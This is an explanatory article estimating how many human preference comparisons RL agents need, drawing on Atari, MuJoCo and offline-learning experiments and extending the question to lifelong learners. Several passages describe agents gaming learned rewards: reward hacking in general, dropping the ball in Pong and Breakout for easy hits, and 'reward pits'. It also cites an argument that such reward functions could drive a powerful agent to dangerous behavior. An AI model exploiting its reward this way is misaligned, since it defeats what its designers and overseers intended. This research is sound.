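# How much human feedback it would take to steer a lifelong reinforcement learner

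## Learning a reward from comparisons of behavior clips

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts toward actions that bring more reward. Someone has to supply the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for much of what people want from machines. Since 2017, researchers have been able to train agents on complex tasks without such a formula by showing a person two short video clips of the agent, asking which is better, and training a neural network on many such choices to produce the reward.

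Each choice between clips takes a person's time. Experiments have measured how many choices it takes to teach an agent one video game or one simulated gait, always in training runs with a fixed end. Any estimate of how many it would take to steer an agent that keeps learning for as long as anyone uses it has to be extrapolated from these short runs, with its assumptions stated.

### Agents, policies and rewards

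An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state of the environment, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 percent of an immediate one.

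The score in the Atari game Pong supplies the reward, but a robot that helps around a house has no score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that robot as an example of how hard a reward is to specify. Even rewards that look well defined can fail, the survey adds, because agents find ways to collect them without doing what the designer wanted (reward hacking).

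In some early systems, a person watched the agent and gave it rewards directly, on simple tasks. This is impractical for modern agents because they need too much experience. The Atari agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained for 50 million steps each. At 15 steps per second of play, that is roughly 930 hours of footage. Scoring every step separately, at three seconds a step, would take a person about 42,000 hours, or some twenty years of full-time work, for one game.

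### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues got around this by having the person teach a second network, the reward model, which then scores all 50 million steps. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total output of the reward model.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sends them to a rater.
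3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the new version goes back to process 1.

The three processes run without waiting for one another, so the agent keeps practicing while the rater is away. Kaufmann and colleagues treat this as essential to the method's practicality, because the reward model also scores footage that no person ever sees, and the policy improves from those scores.

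The rater compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. Most raters in Christiano and colleagues' benchmark experiments were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, who worked from a short description of the task. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happen and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. The two clips usually start from different states, so a rater who favored a clip because the agent had more lives left would teach the reward model to credit a lucky start.

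In the Atari runs, raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent, and the reward model trained on those comparisons before the policy began to learn. Raters then answered questions less often, with the rate roughly halving as the number of training steps doubled. The early questions give the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones keep the reward model current as the agent reaches new situations. Also to keep it current, the Atari system trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers.

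Christiano and colleagues called this preference-based reinforcement learning. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, and many researchers now use it more broadly to include learning from corrections, numerical ratings and written comments. In 2026 Asghari, Chute and colleagues, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied a version of this loop to language models at Google DeepMind, updating both the reward model and the language model as people's choices came in.

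### How a choice becomes a number

A rater's answer is a choice between two clips, but the agent needs a number at every step. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) for the same sum over clip B. The model assumes that the rater prefers A with probability

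P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

The probability is one half if the sums are equal, 0.73 if A's sum is larger by 1, and 0.95 if it is larger by 3. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other in the same way.

Training then looks for the reward model whose predictions best match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

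loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

Here μ represents the answer, with a weight of 1 on the preferred clip and 0 on the other, or one half on each for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all stored comparisons.

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 1.0 for clip A and 2.0 for clip B (the numbers are invented). The formula then gives a 0.27 chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising A's sum and lowering B's, each in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. With a step size of 0.4, A rises to 1.29 and B falls to 1.71. The predicted chance of A is now 0.40 and the loss is 0.92. The model still ranks B above A, but by less, and a second answer of the same kind would put them nearly level. If the rater had picked B, as the model predicted, the error would have been 0.27 and each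 sum would have moved by 0.11. If the rater had called a tie, each sum would have moved 0.09 toward the other.

In a real system, a neural network estimates the reward, so the two sums can't be adjusted freely as they are in the example. Training on the comparison of A and B changes the network's weights, which also shifts the estimated reward for similar steps in other clips. Without this effect, a few thousand answers could not produce a reward for 50 million steps.

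The formula adds up reward over the clip, so it assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip something good happened. It also depends only on the difference between the two sums, so for clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction. No number of such comparisons can determine that constant, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a fixed average and spread before training the policy on them.

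Raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but the plain formula treats such errors as almost impossible when the gap between the two sums is large. The system's one change to the formula is to assume a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. This turns the predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If the two sums differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, enough to outweigh many correct answers. With the change, the loss cannot exceed 3.

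### Synthetic labels

Much of the research on this method uses a program in place of a human rater. The program adds up the task's true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. These synthetic labels are free and immediate, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and vary one thing at a time.

Simulated raters also exist only for tasks that already have a reward function, and those tasks do not need a rater. Researchers accept this because they can use the true reward, which the agent never sees, to grade the finished policy. Christiano and colleagues covered the score on the Atari screens and withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, since an agent could have learned from those instead of from the comparisons. The field's usual measure is feedback efficiency, which is how well an agent performs on the true reward for a given number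 of comparisons.

Synthetic labels come from a program that uses the true reward, so they contain none of the errors people make through carelessness, fatigue or misreading the instructions. The number of synthetic labels needed is therefore best treated as the number needed from an ideal rater. In the 2017 experiments, human labels usually did somewhat worse than synthetic ones, though they did better on a few tasks, apparently because people gave credit for partial progress that the true reward did not count.

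### Three measures of a feedback budget

The feedback budget is the amount of human judgment that goes into training an agent. Researchers report it in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions.

The most common measure of human feedback is the number of comparisons, which is also the easiest to compare with other work. A second measure is rater hours, the time people spend answering. The third is the share of the agent's experience that a rater has watched.

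Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons per Atari game. Their contractors took three to five seconds over an average question, and they equate 5,000 labels with roughly five hours of work. Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so the rater sees at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55 percent. This is the basis for the paper's often-repeated claim of feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions.

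The paper puts this saving at roughly three orders of magnitude. On the Atari figures, it depends on whether one counts the steps a rater watches or the comparisons a rater makes. The agent takes about 180 steps for each step watched, a saving of a little over two orders of magnitude, and about 9,000 steps for each comparison, a saving of nearly four.

The share is the easiest of the three to misread. If the same agent trained for 100 million steps on the same 5,500 answers, the share would halve, but people would have done just as much work and the agent might be no better. A tiny percentage can mean that the learner uses feedback well, or only that simulated experience is easy to generate. If an agent ran for years and the questions stopped, the share would fall toward zero whether or not the agent was still doing what people wanted.

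The number of comparisons is also an unreliable measure of human hours, because some comparisons take longer than others. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole runs of behavior. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time, because a one-second clip is much quicker to judge. A method that halves the number of comparisons but triples the time each one takes increases total human time by half. Counting comparisons also leaves out some human time, such as the five minutes of play before the first question and the time a rater spends studying pairs before marking them "can't tell".

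The comparison is still the best unit for following the research, since nearly every experiment reports it, but the cost of feedback depends on the hours people spend giving it.

### Agents that never stop learning

All the calculations above assume that training ends. The Atari runs stopped at 50 million steps, and asking questions less often as training proceeds makes sense only if the agent gradually runs out of new situations. A lifelong learner has no fixed list of tasks and keeps changing its policy for as long as it is used.

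Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the most capable future agents will learn from one continuous stream of experience. An example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity over many months and keeps adjusting its advice. They are wary of rewards based on a rater's opinion of an action before its consequences are known, because an agent trained that way cannot discover strategies the rater fails to appreciate. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from measurements such as heart rate or exam results, with the user's expressed satisfaction tuning how the network combines them. They write that in this way "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of ..." but they do not estimate how much human data is needed.

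The question matters most for proposals for brain-like AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering subsystem as mostly hardwired and as the source of the reward signals that shape the learning subsystem. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that a machine with human-like general intelligence built on the brain's principles would be a reinforcement learner of a type nobody has yet invented. Such a machine would need a lifelong source of reward in place of the steering subsystem. One candidate comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), which proposes, as a general research direction, that agents first learn a reward function from their users' feedback and then optimize it. Combining the two ideas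 would make a reward model fitted to human choices the machine's permanent source of reward. Byrnes does not endorse this combination. In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), a reply to Silver and Sutton, he argues that user feedback in their scheme only selects from a set of possible reward functions, all of which would lead a powerful agent to dangerous behavior. More feedback would not help if he is right about that set, but if he is wrong, or if someone finds a better set, people would still have to supply feedback for as long as the agent keeps learning.

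## Comparisons needed for Atari games and simulated locomotion

The best-known figures for human feedback, 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game, come from Christiano and colleagues. They used the same number for every robot task and the same number for every game, regardless of difficulty. When an agent succeeded at a robot task, we know that 700 comparisons were enough, but we don't know whether 200 would have been.

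### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a jointed body has to move. Hopper has one leg, Walker and Cheetah have two, Ant has four, and Swimmer has none. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target, and the last two tasks are to balance a pendulum and a double pendulum.

For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the true reward, on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and on 700 human comparisons. With 700 synthetic labels, agents did nearly as well on all eight tasks as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable and results varied more. With 1,400, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the learned reward is also higher for behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets useful guidance earlier.

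At the contractors' average pace, 700 human comparisons take 35 minutes to an hour. They were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic labels on most tasks, and more useful than 700 on Ant.

The human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones because each human curve shows a single run, while every curve for synthetic labels or the true reward averages five. Reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce very different results, so success in one run could be due to a lucky start rather than a sufficient feedback budget. The Hopper curve is also irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule. On Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. People unfamiliar with the algorithm gave the feedback on the remaining six tasks, with one run each.

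The rewards in these tasks were also easy to learn. The true rewards are simple functions of positions and velocities, with no term more complicated than a square, and a network with two layers of 64 units was large enough to learn them. The reward model received the robot's state as numbers, so it did not have to learn to interpret images.

Raters followed an equally simple rule. For Hopper and Walker, they were to prefer the clip in which the center of the body moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. Christiano and colleagues had removed the original penalty for using large forces at the joints, since raters can't see those forces in a video. The 700 comparisons therefore conveyed a criterion already written down in two sentences, which a rater could check in a 1.5-second clip. A vaguer goal, or one that takes minutes to judge, could well need more comparisons.

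### Seven Atari games

For Atari, the label counts to use are 3,300 and 5,500. The paper's text lists the synthetic budgets as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, which looks like a copying slip. The discussion that follows describes results from 3,300 synthetic labels, and a later set of experiments used 5,500. Christiano and colleagues also write that human labels often did about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic ones, and 3,300 is 40 percent below 5,500. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists the 2017 scores under the same two counts.

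Results differed far more between games than between robots:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true reward.
- In Q\*bert and Seaquest, agents trained on synthetic labels got near that level but took longer. The Q\*bert score rose from 5,000 with 3,300 labels to 13,000 with 5,500.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a good deal but never caught up. The Breakout score was 20 with either budget. Christiano and colleagues mention a score of 50 "with enough labels", which presumably means more than 5,500.
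- In Enduro, a racing game, they scored zero with both budgets.

In Enduro, the agent trained on 5,500 answers from human raters beat the one trained on the true reward. The game gives points for passing other cars, and an agent that drives at random hardly ever passes one, so the true reward did not help much. The human raters tended to favor any progress toward passing. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers did worse than the one trained on the true reward. It never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

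As with the robots, each human result comes from one run, while the other curves are averages of three. The single Q\*bert failure could be due to the raters, the game or bad luck, and there is no way to determine which from this experiment.

### Behaviors that have no score

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviors that, unlike these tasks, had no existing reward function. Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. It kept level for a substantial part of each game but had trouble when the background changed.

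OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the backflip, the method's best-known result, took 900 bits of feedback from a human evaluator. DeepMind (2017) puts it at around 900 pieces. DeepMind also says that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough, and gives new behaviors such as backflips as an example. But in the paper, the backflip took "less than an hour", and the researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviors. They knew how the system learned and what it was likely to get wrong, so a contractor might have needed more than 900 comparisons.

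The new robot behaviors took only a little more feedback than the standard tasks, which is encouraging because the method is meant for goals like these. But there was no true reward to measure against, so the evidence that the behaviors worked is a set of videos. The behaviors were also easy to recognize within a second or two, and a person watching two clips can tell at once which robot is closer to a flip.

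### Starting from an expert's play

An agent that begins by acting at random gives the rater little to choose between. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by showing the agent recordings of an expert game tester before asking for any comparisons. Their procedure ran as follows:

1. The agent learned to copy the expert's play.
2. A rater compared clips of the resulting behavior, and the reward model trained on the answers.
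3. The agent practiced on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. The agent then played for 50 million steps, with further comparisons arriving along the way.

In some runs, the system also generated labels without a rater. It paired each clip from the first batch with a random clip of the expert and labeled the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the largest budget.

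The experiments covered nine games. Six were from the 2017 set, from which Space Invaders was left out because there were no recordings of it. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. The full budget was 6,800 labels, and the smaller ones were 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels were synthetic. Ibarz and colleagues assume a person gives 750 labels an hour, so the budgets would take one person between one and a half and nine hours.

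In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress at any of the four budgets. Points are rare in both games, and when neither clip contains any, the synthetic label is a tie. A reward model trained mostly on ties can't guide the agent. More comparisons of the same aimless play don't help, because the useful behavior never appears in a clip. In Hero, too, more comparisons brought no improvement without recordings.

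These three games and Q\*bert improved greatly with recordings. In Q\*bert, the smallest budget with recordings beat the full budget without them. The Q\*bert recordings contain about 84 minutes of play, so the smallest budget with recordings took roughly three hours of human time, compared with nine for the full budget alone. A single recorded game was often enough for a clear gain, and half the recordings gave scores similar to the full set.

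Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. That time includes the expert's play, but an hour of it counts the same as an hour of a contractor's labeling. They scaled the scores in all nine games so that 0 was random play and 1 was the best result in any setup. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score in any game was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

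The saving is an average over games with very different results. Recordings made no significant difference in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, and may have made a small one in Seaquest. They hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played it poorly. His recorded games averaged 641 points, while agents trained on comparisons alone scored 1,400 or more. In Private Eye, copying the expert already worked well, and adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the automatic labels were included.

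Imitation alone did poorly in most games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat it in seven of the nine. In Pong and Enduro the agents outplayed the expert, which even perfect imitation cannot do.

Ibarz and colleagues also compare their scores with those of the same learning algorithm trained on recordings and the true reward. The agents trained on comparisons scored higher in Pong and Private Eye and lower in the other seven games. The largest gap was in Seaquest, a submarine game, where they scored 500 and the agents trained on the true reward scored 12,400. The submarine has to surface for air, which the agents trained on comparisons never learned to do. As in 2017, they got no signal when a game ended, only a small penalty that they had to learn from the labels, and they gained more by staying down and shooting than they lost when the air ran out. The labels also didn't show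 how much more a rescued diver is worth than a fish. More comparisons of the same kind might not have closed a gap like this.

### Budgets on the same tasks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on Hopper, Walker and Cheetah still uses hundreds of comparisons when the agent has to gather its own experience from scratch. Methods that let the agent explore before the first question, or reuse its old experience, have needed fewer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which the user sorts clips into two groups and picks the better group, so that each choice yields several labels. They used it to teach Hopper to do a double backflip from 1,032 labels in 34 minutes, Walker to do the splits from 616 labels in 40 minutes, and Cheetah to stand up from 601 labels in about 35 minutes.

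For the double backflip, a person gave one label every two seconds, compared with up to four seconds per label for the single backflip in 2017. Labeling could be done faster, but the number of labels did not fall. As in 2017, the people who had built the system gave the feedback.

Kompatscher and colleagues also tested the interface with simulated users who made 400 comparisons per task. Averaged over six tasks, scores were 69 percent higher than with ordinary pairs. Part of the advantage comes from extra labels, because the groups produced 690 on average and the pairs produced 400. The simulated users also chose groups by looking up the true reward, which a real person could only estimate by eye. When the system chose the groups and every method used the same number of labels, groups did worse than ordinary pairs.

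Experiments in offline learning, where the agent learns only from stored recordings, have used far fewer comparisons. In *OPRIDE*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), fifteen people each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. Each agent therefore learned from 750 answers if they were pooled, or 50 if it learned from one person. The agents scored 257 in Breakout and about 13,500 in Q\*bert. In 2017, agents trained on 5,500 synthetic labels had scored 20 and 13,000 in the same games.

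An offline agent doesn't have to discover good play if the recordings already contain some, so it would be a mistake to read this as a saving of 85 percent or more. The robot results of Yang and colleagues show the effect of the recordings, because the number of comparisons stays at ten while the recordings change. The scores below are on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

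| Robot | Mediocre recordings | Mediocre and expert recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39 | 92 |
| Walker | 73 | 110 |
| Cheetah | 42 | 87 |

Given the same ten comparisons, three rival methods scored between 108 and 109 on Walker with expert recordings, nearly the same as the new method. On that task, the recordings seem to determine the result, and the comparisons add little. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also starts from stored experience, and its results on a walking task get gradually worse with fewer comparisons. Below 500 comparisons, they trail a rival method by less than 10 percent. A lifelong learner would have plenty of recordings of its own past, but none of good behavior in a situation it has never encountered.

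Offline learning makes it easier to repeat an experiment with human labels, because the same answers can train several agents. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports averages over five runs. On Walker with expert recordings, agents scored 91 with human labels and 108 with synthetic ones, while on Hopper the scores were about the same. The single runs of 2017 were not enough to establish a difference as large as the one on Walker.

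### Why the counts are not like for like

The learning algorithm alone can change what a budget buys. Christiano and colleagues used a version of A3C for Atari, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Both groups trained nearly the same reward model on synthetic labels, and without recordings the scores came out like this:

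| Game | A3C, 3,300 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In Enduro and BeamRider, the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the number of labels. With DQN, scores in BeamRider and Q\*bert were lower with twice as many labels. This is probably variation between runs, since each setup had only three and more feedback is unlikely to be harmful in itself. A3C did poorly in Enduro with 5,500 labels because it struggled to explore, so that result doesn't show that the game needs more feedback.

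The reward model has more to learn on Atari because it starts from raw images. From the same few thousand comparisons, it has to learn both to recognize objects, such as a ball or a submarine, and to judge which behavior is good. This may account for much of the gap between 700 comparisons for locomotion and 5,500 for Atari, though nobody has measured this effect separately.

The comparison counts also leave out the information about the task that the agent got from an expert's recordings, automatic labels and stored experience. The meaning of a label has also changed, from one human decision in 2017 to a fraction of a decision in the groupwise interface.

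Matching the results of training on the true reward can also mean different things. The agent may have learned well from the comparisons, or training on the true reward may work badly, as in Enduro. For these reasons, it is best to read the table below one row at a time. "Program" means synthetic labels. Rows marked "with recordings" also include the automatic labels, and their results list the score from comparisons before the score from the true reward.

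| Task | Comparisons | Label source | Result relative to the true reward | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | Program | Nearly equal on all eight | Christiano and colleagues |
| Eight robot tasks | 1,400 | Program | Slightly better | Christiano and colleagues |
| Eight robot tasks | 700 | People, one run each | Typically slightly below 700 program labels; above them on Ant | Christiano and colleagues |
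| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 | Program | Equal or close | Christiano and colleagues |
| Q\*bert, Seaquest | 3,300 or more | Program | Close in the end, but slower | Christiano and colleagues |
| Breakout, Space Invaders | 3,300 or more | Program | Worse | Christiano and colleagues |
| Enduro | 5,500 | People, one run | Better | Christiano and colleagues |
| Q\*bert | 5,500 | People, one run | Never cleared the first level | Christiano and colleagues |
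| Hopper backflip | 900 | The researchers | No true reward exists | Christiano and colleagues |
| Cheetah on one leg | 800 | The researchers | No true reward exists | Christiano and colleagues |
| Enduro, level with other cars | About 1,300 | The researchers | No true reward exists | Christiano and colleagues |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, no recordings | 1,133 to 6,800 | Program | No progress | Ibarz and colleagues |
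| BeamRider, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 4,100 against 5,170 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Breakout, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 85 against 310 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Enduro, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 1,200 against 1,930 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Hero, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 35,000 against 106,000 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Montezuma's Revenge, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 3,000 against 4,640 | Ibarz and colleagues |
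| Pong, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 19 against 11 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Private Eye, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 52,000 against 42,500 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Q\*bert, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 14,000 against 21,800 | Ibarz and colleagues |
| Seaquest, with recordings | 6,800 | Program | 500 against 12,400 | Ibarz and colleagues |

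## How much one comparison tells the learner

Most of the budgets above count answers from an error-free program. People make mistakes and take several seconds over each answer, so the same number of comparisons from them takes longer and gives the learner less information. Information theory offers a way to estimate how much less.

### Bits per comparison and per hour

One bit is the information in the answer to a two-way question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A choice between two clips therefore carries at most one bit. (The tie button adds a third answer and raises the limit to 1.58 bits, but only if raters call ties as often as they pick either clip.)

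Mistakes lower the figure. If a rater picks the wrong clip with probability e, and the learner can't tell which answers are wrong, each comparison carries

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) bits.

At e = 0.1, the last two terms come to −0.33 and −0.14, which leaves 0.53 bits. Getting one answer in ten wrong removes nearly half the information because the learner can't tell which answers are wrong, so it can't fully trust any of them.

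A rater who takes three to five seconds per comparison makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. If 10 percent of them are wrong, an hour of rating yields roughly 380 to 640 bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimate a few hundred bits per hour but don't show a calculation. Their assumed rate of 750 labels an hour and the mistake rates of 5 to 10 percent they observed among their contractors give about 400 to 535 bits, which is consistent with their estimate.

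| Wrong answers | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for one bit | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.0 | 720 to 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 510 to 860 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 380 to 640 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 280 to 470 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 200 to 330 |
| 33% | 0.08 | 12 | 60 to 100 |

Christiano and colleagues built a 10 percent chance of a random answer into their formula. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this case belongs in the 5 percent row.

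At 0.53 bits each, the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game come to about 2,900 bits of information, the size of a 365-character text file. The reward model doesn't learn directly from all of them, because Ibarz and colleagues set aside 37 percent of their labels to check whether the network was memorizing answers instead of learning a general rule.

The table also assumes the learner gave each clip an even chance of winning. If it was already 90 percent confident in one clip, and the rater errs 10 percent of the time, the answer provides only 0.21 bits.

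A comparison also leaves out how much better the winning clip was. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing clips with rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link these clips through rewards in between.

A score can carry more bits than a comparison. Christiano and colleagues tested whether scores work better by giving the reward model the exact total reward of each clip instead of a choice between clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard for a network to fit. On Atari, where they reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. They also found that people compare clips more consistently than they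 score them. So the number of bits limits what a learner can get from an hour of rating, but it does not predict how well the agent will perform.

### Clip length and judging time

A longer clip shows the rater more behavior, but the rater still makes only one choice. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame.

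"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested single-frame clips on the robot tasks. Performance differed greatly, and the paper concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The labels were synthetic, so the loss didn't come from people misreading a still image. A more likely reason is that a choice between two frames gives the reward model information about only two moments. The standard robot clips last 15 to 60 steps, so a choice between two of them covers 30 to 120 moments. That choice doesn't show which moments decided it, so it gives less information per frame.

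Clips of moderate length make the best use of raters' time. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, so adding a little footage takes almost no extra time to judge. With longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, while each answer still carried at most one bit. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range. In Atari, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

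Comparisons give the learner less information per hour when a goal takes longer to recognize than a backflip. If a rater had to watch ten minutes of each behavior, one after the other, each comparison would take 20 minutes. At three comparisons an hour and a 10 percent error rate, the learner would get 1.6 bits an hour, a few hundred times less than from short clips.

### Human labels against synthetic ones

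In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, one human comparison was usually as useful as 0.5 to 1 synthetic labels on the robot tasks, and often about 0.6 on Atari. Matching the results of a given number of synthetic labels would therefore take one to two times as many human comparisons for the robots, and often about 1.7 times as many for Atari.

Random mistakes could account for the Atari figure. With an error rate of 8 percent, each comparison carries 0.6 bits, 40 percent less than a perfect label. Ibarz and colleagues later observed a range of error rates that includes 8 percent. The close match may be partly luck, since each human result came from one run. Christiano and colleagues suggest two other causes. Different contractors labeling the same run may have judged by different standards, and they worked at an uneven pace, so too many labels came from the same narrow stretch of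 the agent's experience.

Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels to measure the effect of mistakes alone. Errors at the rates they had seen in people made little difference in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Few comparisons in that game provide any information about the score, so each wrong one probably matters more.

People also miss distinctions that a program can detect. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the color of tiles by jumping on them, the reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. This mattered little, because the learned reward still followed the score closely over longer stretches of play.

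### When raters teach a different goal

Sometimes a rater's answers differ from the synthetic labels because the rater is rewarding something other than the score. Giving credit for steps toward a goal, which researchers call shaping, helped in two of the 2017 tasks. In Enduro, the raters gave credit for progress toward passing a car. For the four-legged Ant, Christiano and colleagues told raters to consider first whether the robot was standing upright and only then its speed. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' version was more useful, and the agent did significantly better than with synthetic labels. Part of that advantage came from the written instructions, which told the raters something about the task that the synthetic labels did not convey as well.

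The human raters in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues were less successful. They compared clips from agents that had already practiced on an expert's recordings, and their labels beat synthetic ones only in BeamRider, probably because of shaping. Human labels did clearly worse in three games:

- In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It was then sometimes worth the agent's while to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.
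- In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalized deaths, which do not affect the game's score, and the agent became passive. The mistakes in the labels made this worse.

The labels also showed that the rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating the same useless behavior instead of exploring more.

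Extra comparisons average out random mistakes but reinforce a consistent preference for the wrong thing. Pong is a partial exception, since the agent improved significantly with more human feedback. The problem would also be hard to notice for a goal without a score. Ibarz and colleagues could see that the Breakout rater had taught the wrong lesson because they could check the game's score.

### Programs that imitate human error

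Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around programs that imitate human faults. Each simulated rater starts from the true reward and has one fault:

| Simulated rater | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10 percent of the time |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs more often on close pairs |
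| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10 percent less weight than the step after it |

The myopic rater gives the first step of a 50-step clip less than 1 percent of the weight it gives the last step, so its judgment depends almost entirely on how the clip ends.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setup, using an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one called PEBBLE. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect rater and with those that skip pairs or call ties, but they often did poorly with the two raters that give wrong answers. Lee and colleagues also tried softening every label, from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, much like the 2017 correction for random answers, but this barely helped in a test on one walking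 task.

On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the raters that skipped pairs or called ties were more useful than the perfect one. The perfect rater always names a winner, even if the two clips are almost identical, and the reward model is then trained to fit a difference that hardly matters. Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar in Enduro, where clips that look alike can differ by a single point. Their reward model failed to predict many of these labels, yet the agent learned to play well from the large differences, such as crashes. This is mildly encouraging for a lifelong learner, because raters can skip some of the hardest judgments with little harm to learning.

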